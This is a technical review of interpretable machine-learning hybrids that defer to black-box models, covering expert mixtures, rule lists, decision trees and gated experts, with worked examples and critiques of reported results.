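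### Is PCBM-h the better hybrid?

On all the images, PCBM-h scores one to four points higher than the experts plus residual network in six tests. The exception is SIIM-ISIC, where the experts plus residual network lead by three points, although a PCBM-h with a logic network matches their score of 0.82.

Ghosh and colleagues reply that the two methods have different aims. PCBM-h trains its correction on the whole dataset to fix the interpretable model's mistakes. They did not design their own residual network to fix the experts' mistakes, and they expect it to lower the overall score because it receives the hardest images.

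The reply is reasonable but limited. In PCBM-h, the opaque correction can change any label, so the interpretable part never determines a prediction alone. In the ResNet-101 experiment on birds, accepting a one-point loss in accuracy lets experts decide 90% of the labels without the black box.

Hard images explain only part of the loss. With the transformer on the animal images, the experts label 94% of the images with 97% accuracy, so they label 91% of all images correctly. The hybrid as a whole gets 94% right, which means the residual network is correct on only about half of the remaining 6%. The original black box makes mistakes on about 1% of all the images, so it must get at least five-sixths of that 6% right. If Ghosh and colleagues had sent the uncovered images to the original black box, the hybrid would have scored about 96% or more. The gap is too large to come from rounding, and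 retraining the network's head probably caused it.

The bird figures are harder to reconcile. With ResNet-101, the table implies the residual network is right on about 66% of its photographs, but Ghosh and colleagues measured 82.5% for the last head. Rounding doesn't explain this difference either.

The follow-up on chest x-rays has better results. Ghosh and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each of five diseases, with the coverage targets per class that they had introduced for rare conditions. The experts covered 90% to 97% of the test images and equalled or beat the black box on every disease, though again only on covered images. The scores for all images are more modest:

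| Disease | Black box | PCBM with one logic network | PCBM-h with a logic network | Experts plus residual network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Pneumonia | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Collapsed lung (pneumothorax) | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Here the hybrid scores only one point below the black box and no longer scores below PCBM-h. The gain over a single logic network is largest for pneumothorax, which appears in only about 750 of 24,000 test images.

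### Ten concepts, kept or removed

Ghosh and colleagues tested in several ways whether the experts' concepts matter to the prediction, because a good score does not establish that they do. Their main figures come from the bird dataset with the transformer.

The completeness score measures how much of the black box's accuracy one can recover from a few concepts. For each model, Ghosh and colleagues took the concepts with the highest attention weights. They trained a small network to turn the scores for those concepts back into an image embedding, and passed the result to the black box's own head. The score is

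$$
\eta = \frac{a_{\text{concepts}} - a_{\text{random}}}{a_{\text{black box}} - a_{\text{random}}},
$$

where the three terms are the accuracy recovered from the concepts, the accuracy of guessing and the accuracy of the black box. A score of 1 means that the concepts recover everything, and 0 means that they are no better than guessing.

With ten concepts, the experts scored 0.9 and the single logic network 0.75. For a black box with 92% accuracy on 200 species, these scores correspond to accuracies of about 83% and 69%. The result fits the idea behind the method, since different experts can rank the concepts for the same species differently.

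The test has two weaknesses. The concept scores are continuous similarities, and ten of them can hold more information than ten yes-or-no answers from a birdwatcher. The rankings also differ between classes. If the choice of concepts depends on the class the expert predicted, the choice itself reveals something about the label, and may reveal more with several experts.

In the second test, Ghosh and colleagues set the ten most important concepts to zero and measured how far accuracy fell.

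| Model | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Experts | 53% |
| PCBM with one logic network | 42% |
| Concept bottleneck model with one logic network | 28% |

The experts depend on the concepts they rank highest, which is a minimum requirement for an explanation. Ghosh and colleagues interpret the larger fall as a sign that the experts pick more meaningful concepts. It could equally mean that the experts are more fragile, since a model that spreads its weight over many concepts is less affected by losing ten. A value of zero also means that the bird lacks the feature, so the test feeds the model descriptions of birds that may not exist, and it barely affects a rule that relies on a feature being absent.

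Both tests look at ten concepts, which suits the transformer better than ResNet-101. The experts drawn from ResNet-101 needed about 80 concepts on average to explain a photograph of a rhinoceros auklet, while one of the transformer's experts needed six.

### Correcting concepts by hand

Ghosh and colleagues simulated a person correcting wrong concept scores by replacing the top-ranked scores with the dataset's annotations. The experts gained more from the corrections than the baselines did.

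Later experts take harder images, so a person with limited time for corrections could check only those. When Ghosh and colleagues corrected 20 concepts on the bird photographs that the last two experts had taken, accuracy rose from 91% to 96%. A single label predictor does not sort images by difficulty in this way, although one could rank its predictions by confidence, which Ghosh and colleagues did not try.

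The gain of five points is probably an upper limit on what a real birdwatcher would achieve. Ghosh and colleagues used annotations cleaned by a procedure similar to Koh and colleagues' majority vote, which gives every photograph of a species the same concepts. Eight yes-or-no answers are enough in principle to tell 200 species apart, so 20 corrections of that kind could come close to identifying the species.

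### Finding and removing a shortcut

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. The Waterbirds dataset, where the task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds, contains one by design. Its makers cut birds out of the CUB photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that most landbirds appear in front of forest or bamboo and most waterbirds in front of an ocean or lake.

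Ghosh and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 network on these pictures, and it learned to use the backgrounds as a cue. It recognised 96% of the waterbirds on water but only 67% of those on land. Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2023) describe in *Tackling Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* how they used the experts to find the cue and check that it had been removed.

1. Detection. They added the backgrounds to the list of concepts and extracted experts from the biased network. For a waterbird that the network had mistaken for a landbird, the expert's rule included "forest".
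2. Removal. They inserted Metadata Normalization layers between the blocks of the network and trained it further. In each batch of images, such a layer estimates by regression how much of the network's internal features the background can predict, and subtracts that part.
3. Verification. They trained a new concept predictor on the corrected network and extracted new experts. The new rules contained no backgrounds.

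The new experts recognised between 89% and 91% of the waterbirds on both backgrounds, so the gap between backgrounds shrank from 29 points to about two.

The third step is weaker evidence than it seems. After the correction, all the background concepts fell below the 70% accuracy cut-off, so the procedure excluded them from the experts' inputs. The experts' rules therefore could not mention "forest", whatever the network was doing. Better evidence is that the gap closed and that the backgrounds became hard to detect from the network's features.

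Detection also requires that someone thought to put "forest" on the list. An auditor with the same suspicion could sort the test pictures by background and compare the accuracies. Beyond that comparison, the rule links the cue to one particular mistake. Ghosh and colleagues support this with example photographs, but do not count how many of the biased network's mistakes came with a rule that mentioned a background.

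The experiments also compared the result with other ways of removing shortcuts. The usual measure is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background. GroupDRO, one of the strongest alternatives, concentrates training on whichever combination currently has the highest loss.

| Model | Average accuracy | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.0% | 63.7% |
| GroupDRO | 91.8% | 90.6% |
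| Black box after Metadata Normalization | 95.0% | 94.4% |
| Experts from that black box | 91.0% (coverage 91%) | 93.7% (coverage 87%) |
| Experts plus residual network | 90.2% | 92.1% |

The last two rows cannot be right as reported. An average over the four combinations cannot be lower than the worst of them, yet Ghosh and colleagues give 90.2% for the average and 92.1% for the worst. The experts' 93.7% is also hard to reconcile with the 89% to 91% for waterbirds. Perhaps the two columns come from different sets of test pictures. Until someone explains these discrepancies, the experts' lead over GroupDRO is unreliable.

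Even taken at face value, the table's results show that Metadata Normalization made the repair, while the experts only identified the cue. The corrected black box has the highest worst-case accuracy, and replacing it with experts lowers that accuracy.

### Moving the experts to another hospital

Networks that read x-rays often do worse on images from a different hospital, because the scanners and procedures differ. Ghosh and colleagues reasoned that the rules linking findings to diseases should transfer better between hospitals than the network's features. They trained experts on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of x-rays from a Boston hospital, and transferred them to CheXpert, a collection from Stanford.

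The Stanford images have disease labels but no concept labels. Ghosh and colleagues ran the Boston network on a small sample of them, kept the images it classified correctly, and used the Boston model's concept scores as concept labels for those images. They then trained a new concept predictor on this sample and the rest of the Stanford images, which they used without labels. Finally, they trained the gates and experts for five more passes over the small sample. They transferred only the first three experts for each disease, since the later ones handle images that were already hard in the Boston data.

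The samples contained 2.5% to 15% of the Stanford training data. For comparison, Ghosh and colleagues fine-tuned the whole black box on the same samples, also for five passes. The experts' AUROC was about 5% higher on average than the fine-tuned black box's for effusion and enlarged hearts. Ghosh and colleagues don't claim a similar lead for the third disease, oedema.

As before, the experts label only the images they accept, while the black box labels all of them. This difference may account for some or all of the 5%. Five passes may also be too few for a large network, which has far more parameters to adjust than three small ones.

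Fine-tuning the experts takes less computation than fine-tuning the black box, but the saving is much smaller than reported. With 2.5% of the Stanford data, the reported figures are about 776 trillion operations for the black box and 6.5 billion for the experts, a ratio of roughly 120,000 to one. But an image network of this type needs billions of operations for a single x-ray, so the smaller figure can only include the gates and experts, which work on a short list of concept scores. Getting those scores still requires running the image network on thousands of x-rays and training the new concept predictor. The remaining saving comes from running the image network forward without retraining it.

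*Bridging the Gap* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2023) also reports efficient transfer with limited data. It is a workshop paper by the same group with the same published code, so it does not independently confirm the result.

### Has anyone repeated the experiments?

All the results above come from one research group. The code has been public since 2023, but no independent group appears to have published a replication by late 2026.

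The method has also had little influence on later work on concept models. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) sorts more than 100 publications on concept bottleneck models into a table that includes the original PCBM paper but not "route, interpret, repeat". One reason may be that a model with a black-box fallback is not strictly a bottleneck.

The closest thing to an outside test comes from *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2026). They trained mixtures of one to five interpretable experts on the same bird and animal datasets, but without a black box, and did not compare them with Ghosh and colleagues' method. Their results support part of that method's premise. Using several experts recovered accuracy when they removed concepts from the list, and on tasks where the link between concepts and label varied from input to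 input.

They also found that the form of the expert strongly affects performance. Mixtures of strict logical rules, which join concepts with AND, did well on short lists of concepts but had error rates near 100% on the full bird dataset. De Santis and colleagues attribute this to a single wrong concept making a whole rule fail. Ghosh and colleagues' experts avoid this problem because they compute the label from graded concept scores, not from the extracted rules. The accuracies Ghosh and colleagues report are therefore those of the networks. They did not report how often the extracted rules alone would identify the right species in new photographs.

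## How are rules and decision trees trained to hand examples to a black box?

Training a rule or tree hybrid usually means searching for the interpretable model that minimizes the sum of three quantities: the whole hybrid's errors, the complexity of the rules, and the number of examples that go to the black box. The methods differ in how they search, whether they train the black box before or after the rules, and how a user sets the coverage. Unlike the experts in "route, interpret, repeat", the rules and trees below compute the labels themselves and also act as the gate.

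### Three costs in one objective

Ferry and colleagues write the general objective as

$$
\frac{\text{errors of the whole hybrid}}{N} + \lambda K + \beta\,\frac{\text{deferred examples}}{N}.
$$

Here *N* is the number of training examples and *K* measures complexity, for example as the number of rules. λ is the penalty for a rule and β is the penalty for deferral, both in units of error. With 1,000 training examples, λ = 0.01 makes each rule count as much as ten errors, and β = 0.05 makes deferring 100 examples count as much as five errors.

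Suppose a new rule would take 300 examples from the black box and mislabel 18 of them, while the black box mislabels 12. The rule adds six errors and a complexity penalty of ten, but it lowers the deferral penalty by 0.05 × 300 = 15. The total rises by one, so the rule is left out. With a deferral penalty of 0.1 per example, the reduction is 30, so the total falls and the rule is included.

### Which part should train first?

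Most methods start with a trained black box and then fit the rules, an order that Ferry and colleagues call "Post-Black-Box". The search can then count exactly how many errors a rule would add or remove. Rules can also correct the black box, as rule 1 did for photograph 2 in the warbler example. This order also lets an organisation add rules to a system it already runs.

In the opposite order, "Pre-Black-Box", the rules first take the examples they can label well, and the black box then trains with an emphasis on the rest. The search cannot look for rules that fix the black box's mistakes, because the black box does not exist yet. In return, the black box can specialise. Training it only on the leftover examples would risk overfitting when few remain, so Ferry and colleagues keep the whole training set and change the weights:

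$$
w_i = \frac{e^{\alpha u_i}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha u_j}},
$$

where *u*<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 if no rule covers example *i* and 0 if a rule does. If the rules cover 900 of 1,000 examples, the other 100 have 10% of the total weight at α = 0, 23% at α = 1 and 45% at α = 2. At α = 10 they have practically all of it.

Ferry and colleagues tested the weights on three datasets, with coverage from 25% to 95%. One of their black boxes was AdaBoost, a collection of small trees built in sequence. With α = 2, its test accuracy on the uncovered examples improved in 93% of the experiments. The largest gain for any setting was 2.27 percentage points, on employment data at 95% coverage. On census data at the same coverage, strong specialisation led to overfitting.

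Training both parts at once could in theory find the best combination, but it would tie the method to one kind of black box. Ferry and colleagues leave it for future work.

The six methods below make different choices about order and coverage.

| Method | Interpretable part | When the black box trains | How the user sets coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid Rule Set | positive and negative rules | first | a deferral price |
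| Companion Rule List | one ordered list | first | by choosing where the list stops |
| HybridCORELS | one ordered list | first or last | a hard minimum |
| Greedy decision list | one ordered list | at any time | a target |
| Partially interpretable tree | one tree | first | a deferral price or a hard limit |
| Multistage Defer Trees | a chain of trees | first, and again after each tree | a deferral price |

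### Hybrid Rule Set: a random search over two sets of rules

Wang and Lin describe in full how to train Hybrid Rule Set, the method behind Wang's heart-disease example. An example that fits any positive rule gets the positive label, one that fits only negative rules gets the negative label, and one that fits no rule goes to the black box. Complexity is the total number of conditions, so a rule with two conditions adds twice as much complexity as a rule with one.

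A standard rule-mining program first lists candidate rules that apply to many examples. Even 300 candidates can form 2<sup>300</sup> different sets, far too many to try. The search therefore starts with no rules at all, which is the pure black box, and changes one rule at a time. Each step pursues one of three aims, chosen at random with about equal probability:

1. To simplify the model, it removes a rule.
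2. To raise coverage, it adds a rule.
3. To reduce errors, it picks a misclassified training example. If the black box mislabelled the example, the search adds a rule that labels it correctly. If a positive rule did, the search removes that rule. If a negative rule did, the search either removes that rule or adds a positive one, which takes precedence.

The search always accepts a change that lowers the objective. It also accepts some changes that raise it, so that it does not get stuck with a set of rules that no single change can improve. The probability of accepting a worse set is

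$$
\exp\!\left(-\frac{\text{increase in the objective}}{\text{temperature}}\right), \qquad \text{temperature} = C_0^{\,1-t/T},
$$

at step *t* of *T*. Wang and Lin intend the temperature to fall, so that the search becomes stricter. As printed, however, the formula always ends at a temperature of 1, whatever the value of *C*<sub>0</sub>. A change that adds one error per hundred examples raises the objective by 0.01, and at temperature 1 the search would accept it 99% of the time. The code may scale these quantities differently.

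Wang and Lin shorten the search with two kinds of limit. Before the search, they delete rules that cover too few examples to offset the penalty for their conditions. With 1,000 examples and a penalty of 0.01 per condition, this removes positive rules that cover fewer than ten examples. This limit is slightly too strict because it ignores the reward that even a small rule earns for coverage. During the search, they use the best objective value found so far to calculate the most conditions the optimal model can have and the least it must cover. If the current rules have too many conditions, the next step must remove a rule, and if they cover too little, it must add one.

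The random search makes coverage hard to control. When Ferry and colleagues reran it with 20 different penalties for deferring to the black box, the same penalty produced different coverage from run to run. On census records, coverage jumped from 0 to 50% at a penalty of around 0.01.

### Companion Rule List: several hybrids from one list

Pan, Wang and Hara designed Companion Rule List in 2020 to let users choose the coverage after training. As Ferry and colleagues describe it, the method learns one ordered list of rules, and the black box can take over after any of them. With the two rules in the warbler example, the black box could take over after either rule 1 or rule 2.

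The training objective therefore has to reward the whole series of hybrids. It uses the area under the coverage-accuracy curve, with a penalty for long lists, so the order of the rules matters. Suppose rules A and B each cover a separate 30% of the data. A leaves the hybrid's accuracy unchanged, and B lowers it by four points. With both rules, coverage is 60% and accuracy falls by four points in either order. But a user who stops after the first rule loses no accuracy if that rule is A and four points if it is B.

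This method also relies on a random local search, so the available stopping points vary from run to run. Ferry and colleagues trained it with ten random seeds on records of Florida defendants. In half of the runs, a user who wanted at least 50% coverage had to accept about 75%.

### HybridCORELS: an exact search with a minimum coverage

Ferry and colleagues' own method, HybridCORELS, replaces the random search with an exact one and lets the user set a minimum coverage. It builds on CORELS, a 2017 algorithm that finds the best rule list for a given set of candidate rules without trying every list.

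CORELS extends lists one rule at a time. For each partial list, it calculates the lowest objective that any longer version could reach. The errors already made will remain, because later rules cannot relabel examples that earlier rules have taken. Some errors on the remaining examples are also unavoidable, since two examples can have identical features and different labels. Finally, every longer version has at least one more rule. For a partial list of |*r*| rules, this gives the bound

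$$
\frac{\text{errors so far} + \text{unavoidable errors on the rest}}{N} + \lambda\,(|r|+1).
$$

Suppose there are 1,000 examples, the penalty per rule is 0.01, and the best list so far has an objective of 0.10. A partial list of three rules has made 70 errors, and five more are unavoidable. Any extension has at least four rules, so the lower bound on its objective is 0.075 + 0.04 = 0.115. This is above 0.10, so the algorithm discards all extensions without building them. This technique is called branch and bound.

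HybridCORELS keeps this search but accepts a rule list as the best so far only if it covers the required share of the training examples. The objective still includes a penalty for deferral, but the penalty is so small that it only breaks ties.

The training objective depends on which part is trained first. If the black box already exists, the objective counts the rules' errors plus the black box's actual errors on the other examples. If the rules come first, it counts the rules' errors plus the fewest errors any black box could make on the other examples. An extra rule can then never reduce the total, so the search stops extending a rule list once it reaches the minimum coverage.

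In experiments with the rules-first version, coverage on the training data was very close to the minimum, and it barely changed on test data. Ferry and colleagues take this as a sign that higher coverage reduces accuracy. That may be true, but an objective that assumes an almost perfect black box would favour low coverage anyway.

In the rules-first version, the unavoidable errors are the only information about the black box's task. When Ferry and colleagues removed them from the objective, the hybrids did worse at medium and high coverage.

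A completed search proves that no better rule list exists for the training data, chosen penalty weights and candidate rules. These experiments used 230 to 300 candidate rules per dataset, each with one or two conditions. If the black box is trained first, the proof also holds only for that black box's predictions. If the rules are trained first, the proof covers the whole hybrid only if the black box performs as well as the objective assumes.

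### A decision list that does not consult the black box

In *Partially Interpretable Models with Guarantees on Coverage and Accuracy*, Frost, Lipton and colleagues (2024) use a simpler search that doesn't minimise the shared objective. The user sets a target coverage and a minimum size for each rule. In each round, the algorithm picks the rule with the lowest error rate among those that cover enough of the remaining examples, then removes the examples it covers. Once the list reaches the target coverage, the remaining examples go to the black box.

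The following invented case has 1,000 examples and a target of 50%, and each rule must cover at least 100 of the remaining examples.

| Rule | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 mistakes in 300 (5%) | 15 in 200 (7.5%) | 15 in 200 (7.5%), chosen |
| B | 4 in 200 (2%), chosen | | |
| C | 0 in 50, too small | too small | too small |
| D | 9 in 150 (6%) | 9 in 150 (6%), chosen | |

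Rule A starts out better than rule D. But rule B takes 100 of the examples that A had labelled correctly, which raises A's share of mistakes and puts D ahead. The finished list is B, D, A. It covers 55% of the examples and makes 28 mistakes on them.

The minimum size keeps the list short. If every rule takes at least a tenth of the data, the list needs at most five rules to reach 50%. The minimum also excludes rules like C, whose perfect record on 50 examples could be luck. Frost and colleagues use the minimum size to prove how close the list comes to the best possible one in length, coverage and mistakes.

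The weakness of this method is that it ignores the black box's errors when choosing rules. It adds rule D, which has a 6% error rate, whether the black box would mislabel 1% or 10% of the same examples. In the shared objective, these two cases would differ by about 14 errors. The advantage is that the list's owner can replace the black box without retraining the rules.

### When should a leaf of a decision tree defer?

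A decision tree sorts examples with a series of yes-or-no questions. Each example ends up in a leaf, and an ordinary tree gives every example in a leaf the same label. Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026), in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, let a leaf defer to the black box instead. With *n* training examples in the leaf and a deferral price of β, the leaf defers when

$$
\text{errors of the black box} + \beta n < \text{errors of the majority label}.
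$$

Suppose 100 photographs reach a leaf, 70 of warblers and 30 of other birds. Labelling them all "warbler" gives 30 errors, while the black box makes 10.

| Deferral price | Cost of labelling all "warbler" | Cost of deferring | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30 | 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 20 | defer |
| 0.25 | 30 | 10 + 0.25 × 100 = 35 | label "warbler" |

The leaf switches at a deferral penalty of 0.2, the gap between the two error rates. With two classes, no leaf defers at a penalty of 0.5 or more, because the majority label is wrong on at most half of the leaf's examples.

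For a fixed tree and a fixed penalty per deferred example, each leaf's decision is independent of the others. With a hard limit on deferral, deferring one leaf uses up part of the limit, so choosing which leaves to defer is a knapsack problem. Each leaf has a size (its share of the data) and a value (the errors that deferring would prevent). Trees usually have few enough leaves for standard software to solve the problem exactly.

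The hard limit can find hybrids that no penalty produces. Schwartz and colleagues show this with seven examples, a perfect black box and a tree with a single split. One leaf holds three examples, and its majority label gets one wrong. The other holds four, and its majority label gets two wrong.

| What the tree defers | Errors | Total cost at price β |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 3 | 3 |
| the leaf with three examples | 2 | 2 + 3β |
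| the leaf with four examples | 1 | 1 + 4β |
| both leaves | 0 | 7β |

Deferring only the smaller leaf beats deferring nothing if β is below 1/3, but it beats deferring the larger leaf only if β is above 1. No value of β satisfies both conditions. A user who allows at most three deferrals therefore gets two errors with the hard limit and three with any value of β. In larger constructed datasets, this gap approaches a quarter of all examples, but Schwartz and colleagues found that it was much smaller or absent on many random datasets.

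### Does the black box need to influence how the tree grows?

The leaf rule applies to a finished tree. Schwartz and colleagues compare three ways of growing one.

The simplest method, CART-and-convert, starts with CART, a standard algorithm from 1984 that grows a tree by repeatedly choosing the split that best separates the labels. The black box does not influence the choice of splits. The conversion then applies the leaf rule and prunes branches whose benefit does not justify their complexity.

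PI-CART changes how the algorithm judges a split. It scores each leaf by the best mixture of three answers, with probabilities *p*(0), *p*(1) and *p*(defer) that add up to 1. The loss for an example with label *y* is

$$
-\log\bigl(p(y) + p(\text{defer})\cdot[\text{black box is right}]\bigr) + \beta\,p(\text{defer}),
$$

where the square bracket is 1 if the black box labels the example correctly and 0 otherwise. Without deferral, the best average loss equals the entropy of the labels, which is one of CART's usual measures.

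Schwartz and colleagues prove that the best mixture includes some deferral exactly when *J* > β, where *J* is the share of positive examples that the black box labels positive minus the share of negative examples that it labels positive. In the leaf with 100 photographs, suppose the black box recognises 66 of the 70 warblers and mistakes six of the 30 other birds for warblers, so *J* = 0.94 − 0.20 = 0.74. When β = 0.25, the splitting measure still includes a benefit from deferral, although the finished leaf would predict "warbler". PI-CART thus tends to separate regions where the black box is informative from regions where it is not, even if the final tree defers in neither.

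The third method, PI-Branches, uses an exact search to find the best tree. It extends an existing algorithm by giving every potential leaf the lower of the two values in the leaf rule. PI-Branches needs yes-or-no features, and it ran out of memory on the two largest of 20 datasets.

On 15 real datasets, the average scores of these methods were within 0.6 points of each other, so the simple conversion is usually enough. It works well when the black box is about equally accurate everywhere, because training the tree then doesn't need to account for where the black box is more or less accurate. PI-CART and PI-Branches did better on an artificial dataset where the black box's accuracy varied sharply.

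Schwartz and colleagues also used the conversion method as a label predictor for bird photographs. Their tree tests the same 112 concepts that Koh and colleagues used, and it hands some photographs to an image network that works from the pixels. The tree needs at least 200 leaves to cover the 200 species, so they allowed eight questions in a row, which gives up to 256 leaves.

### Why can a chain of small trees defer less than one tree?

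In *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability*, Heile, Seltzer and colleagues (2026) pass deferred examples to a second small tree, then a third, and only at the end to a black box. They train each tree to minimise its errors plus a penalty for every split and every deferral, as in the shared objective. The algorithm tries every possible split, completes both sides with a quick greedy tree, and keeps the split with the lowest total. It then repeats this on each side. The result is usually close to optimal but comes with no proof of optimality.

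If the first tree is already optimal, growing it further where it defers cannot lower the objective. Suppose each error adds 1 to the objective, each deferred example adds 0.1, and each split adds 3. A leaf that defers 100 examples adds 10. If a subtree needs four splits to match the black box's accuracy on those examples, replacing the deferral with that subtree would remove 10 from the objective but add 12, so the leaf continues to defer.

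Suppose the first tree has three such leaves, and the same four splits would work in all of them. A single tree would need a separate copy of the splits under each leaf, and each copy would add 12 to the total penalty while removing only ten. In a chain, all three leaves pass their examples to one shared second tree, so the splits add 12 once and remove 30. The chain can therefore label 300 more examples than the single tree under the same penalties. A shared tree would offer no such gain if each region needed different splits.

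Some of the reduction in practice may come from a change to the objective rather than from chaining. Heile and colleagues' procedure includes an option to lower the penalty for a split in later stages, in proportion to the total weight of the training examples. Later trees can then make splits that the higher penalty ruled out in the first tree.

### Keeping later trees and the black box from overfitting

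A black box that has memorised its training examples makes few errors on them, so any method that uses those errors to decide what to defer will overrate the black box where it has overfitted. Heile and colleagues warn that a hybrid tends to defer in these regions, because a simple tree cannot match the black box's inflated training accuracy there. The black box may then do much worse on new data.

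Their remedy is to train each later stage on more than the deferred examples. Deferred examples have a weight of 1. The weight of a covered example depends on its distance *d* from the deferred region:

$$
w = (1-\mu)\,(1+d)^{-\gamma}.
$$

The distance is the smallest total change to the example's features that would make the chain defer it. The method measures changes in numerical features by rank, so moving from the 60th to the 80th percentile of wing length counts as 0.2. A category that rules the example out of the region adds 0.5.

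With μ = 0.2 and γ = 4, a covered bird beside the deferred region has a weight of almost 0.8. The weight is 0.39 at a distance of 0.2 and 0.05 at a distance of 1. Nearby birds therefore give later stages more data on cases like the deferred ones, while distant birds have little influence. If γ is 0, all covered examples have the same weight, and the scheme matches Ferry and colleagues' weights for a black box trained last. Their α = 2 corresponds to 1 − μ = 0.14.

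The full procedure repeats four steps, for up to six trees in Heile and colleagues' experiments:

1. Train a temporary black box on the weighted data.
2. Train a tree that either labels an example or defers to this black box.
3. Add the tree to the chain if it reduces the number of deferred examples, and stop otherwise.
4. Recalculate the weights around the smaller deferred region.

The last step is to train a black box with the latest weights. Heile and colleagues mostly use XGBoost, which combines many trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

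If the black box is fixed and covered examples have zero weight, the gains of the separate trees add up exactly to the improvement of the whole chain. Heile and colleagues' procedure changes both the black box and the weights between stages, so this result motivates the design but doesn't guarantee that the gains add up this way. Training also doesn't match use, because the first tree learns when to defer to a temporary black box, but in the finished chain its deferred examples go to the second tree. The researchers tried going back to retrain each tree against the stages that follow it. This helped on some datasets, such as one of tic-tac-toe positions, but hurt on several others, and they leave it out by default.

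The chain and MoIE, the set of experts from "route, interpret, repeat", both pass each input through interpretable models in order and retrain the black box for the inputs that remain. MoIE uses a separate neural gate to decide which inputs each expert takes, but the chain uses the questions in each tree, so a person can also read why an example was deferred.

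## What changes when a gate picks among experts, or the black box corrects every example?

The hybrids described so far try their readable models in a fixed order and leave the remaining inputs to a black box. In other designs, one gate chooses among many experts at once, a black box adjusts every score from a readable model, or rules decide only the cases where the black box is unsure. Each design leaves a different part of the decision unexplained.

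| Design | What a person can read | What stays opaque |
|---|---|---|
| Readable gate over readable experts | the choice of expert and its prediction | nothing |
| Neural gate over readable experts | the chosen expert's prediction | why the gate chose that expert |
| Either gate, with a black box as an extra option | predictions for the inputs sent to experts | predictions for the other inputs |
| Neural gate over features | which features the predictor received | how it combined them |
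| Readable score plus a black-box correction | part of every score | the correction |
| Rules for uncertain cases only | the uncertain cases | the confident ones |

### Twenty experts and one gate

Ismail, Arik and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Mixture of Experts*, built a model for tables and time series in which a gate assigns each input to one of several small models. The gate gives expert *i* a weight *w*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*), the weights add up to 1, and the expert with the largest weight makes the prediction. The gate and the experts train together. For an input with true value *y*, the main loss is

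$$
-\log\sum_i w_i(x)\,\frac{e^{-(y-f_i(x))^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}},
$$

where *f*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*) is the prediction of expert *i*.

This loss makes the experts specialise. Suppose two experts have equal weights and miss the true value by 0.2 and 2. Their exponential terms are 0.98 and 0.14, so the first expert supplies 88% of the sum. Training scales each expert's update by its share, so the second expert learns little from this input and can improve on other inputs. An extra penalty keeps experts from going unused. Finally, Ismail and colleagues freeze the experts and continue training only the gate.

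If the gate is also a linear model, the whole system is readable. A two-expert version for electricity demand fits into one if-else statement that compares two weighted sums of past readings and past errors, then applies one of two forecasting formulas. The formulas are nearly identical, with weights of −0.05, −0.29 and 1.17 in one and −0.08, −0.23 and 1.13 in the other. A reader can check every step without learning what distinguishes the two groups of inputs.

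The experts can be of different types. In *A Heterogeneous Mixture of Experts Framework for Interpretable Machine Learning*, Chatterjee, Dey and Bose (2026) use a gate to choose among decision trees, linear classifiers and quadratic classifiers, and report accuracy competitive with random forests.

### Adding a deep network to the experts

Ismail and colleagues also tested a version with a black box. Because the black box is a trained network and the experts start untrained, a single gate might send every input to the network. They therefore used two gates. The first chooses between the network and the group of experts, and the second picks an expert. Raising a penalty on the average weight given to the network sends more inputs to the experts, much as raising the penalty for deferring does in rule hybrids.

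They tried this on daily sales at 1,115 shops, using 20 experts. Some were linear formulas and others were soft decision trees, which send each input down both branches of a split with different weights. The error is root-mean-square error.

| Gate | Available models | Share of inputs explained | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | one soft tree | 100% | 1,181 |
| linear | 20 soft trees | 100% | 821 |
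| neural | 20 soft trees | 100% | 548 |
| linear | 20 linear formulas and the network | 18% | 453 |
| neural | 20 linear formulas and the network | 32% | 507 |
| linear | 20 soft trees and the network | 40% | 487 |
| neural | 20 soft trees and the network | 43% | 452 |
| none | the network alone | 0% | 458 |

The best hybrid matches the black-box network's accuracy while interpretable experts predict 43% of the sales figures. When experts make every prediction, replacing the neural gate with a linear one raises the error from 548 to 821. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in choosing the right expert, and the more accurate version uses a neural network to choose. The "100% explained" in that version's row describes the predictions but not the gate.

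On a dataset of credit scores, the gate sent only 0.2% of applicants to the network. The hybrid's error was 3.29 points, compared with 3.32 for the network alone and 3.37 for a fully readable mixture. If those few applicants accounted for the whole gain over the readable mixture, the readable mixture's errors on them must have been at least 16 points on average. The gain could also come from chance differences between training runs. Either way, a designer could drop the network here and lose very little accuracy.

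### Knowing which features the model used

*Intrinsic User-Centric Interpretability Through Global Mixture of Experts* (Swamy, Montariol and colleagues, 2025) applies the gate to features. Its system, InterpretCC, has two versions. In the first, a neural network takes all the features of an input and produces a mask *M* that sets most of them to zero. A second network, *f*, uses the remaining features to make the prediction *f*(*M*(*x*)). In the second version, people first sort the features into groups, such as a student's regularity or effort. Each group has its own network, and the gate switches on a few of these networks and adds up their weighted outputs.

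The explanation is a short list of the features the model used. A teacher might learn that the model predicted a student would fail an online course based only on how regularly the student studied and their video watching, but not whether irregular study raised or lowered the prediction, because the networks that combine the features can be black boxes.

Even the word "alone" is too strong, because the gate takes every feature as input. A feature missing from the list can still affect the prediction by changing what the gate selects. In an extreme case, the gate could select regularity for students likely to pass and video watching for students likely to fail, and the prediction network could then get the answer from the selection, whatever the values were. The design does not rule this out, although Swamy and colleagues do not report that it happened.

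Across eight datasets, the single-feature and grouped versions of InterpretCC matched or beat an ordinary network's accuracy in 15 of 16 comparisons, although the grouped version's figures come from the best of several variants. The exception was the single-feature version on breast cancer data, which reached 78% accuracy, against 90% for the ordinary network and 95% for the grouped version.

### Does a mixture of concept experts still contain a black box?

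De Santis and colleagues use no black-box fallback, but their selector, a neural network, assigns each photograph to an expert using the image rather than the concepts. They list this as a limitation because a person can read every expert but can't see why one was chosen.

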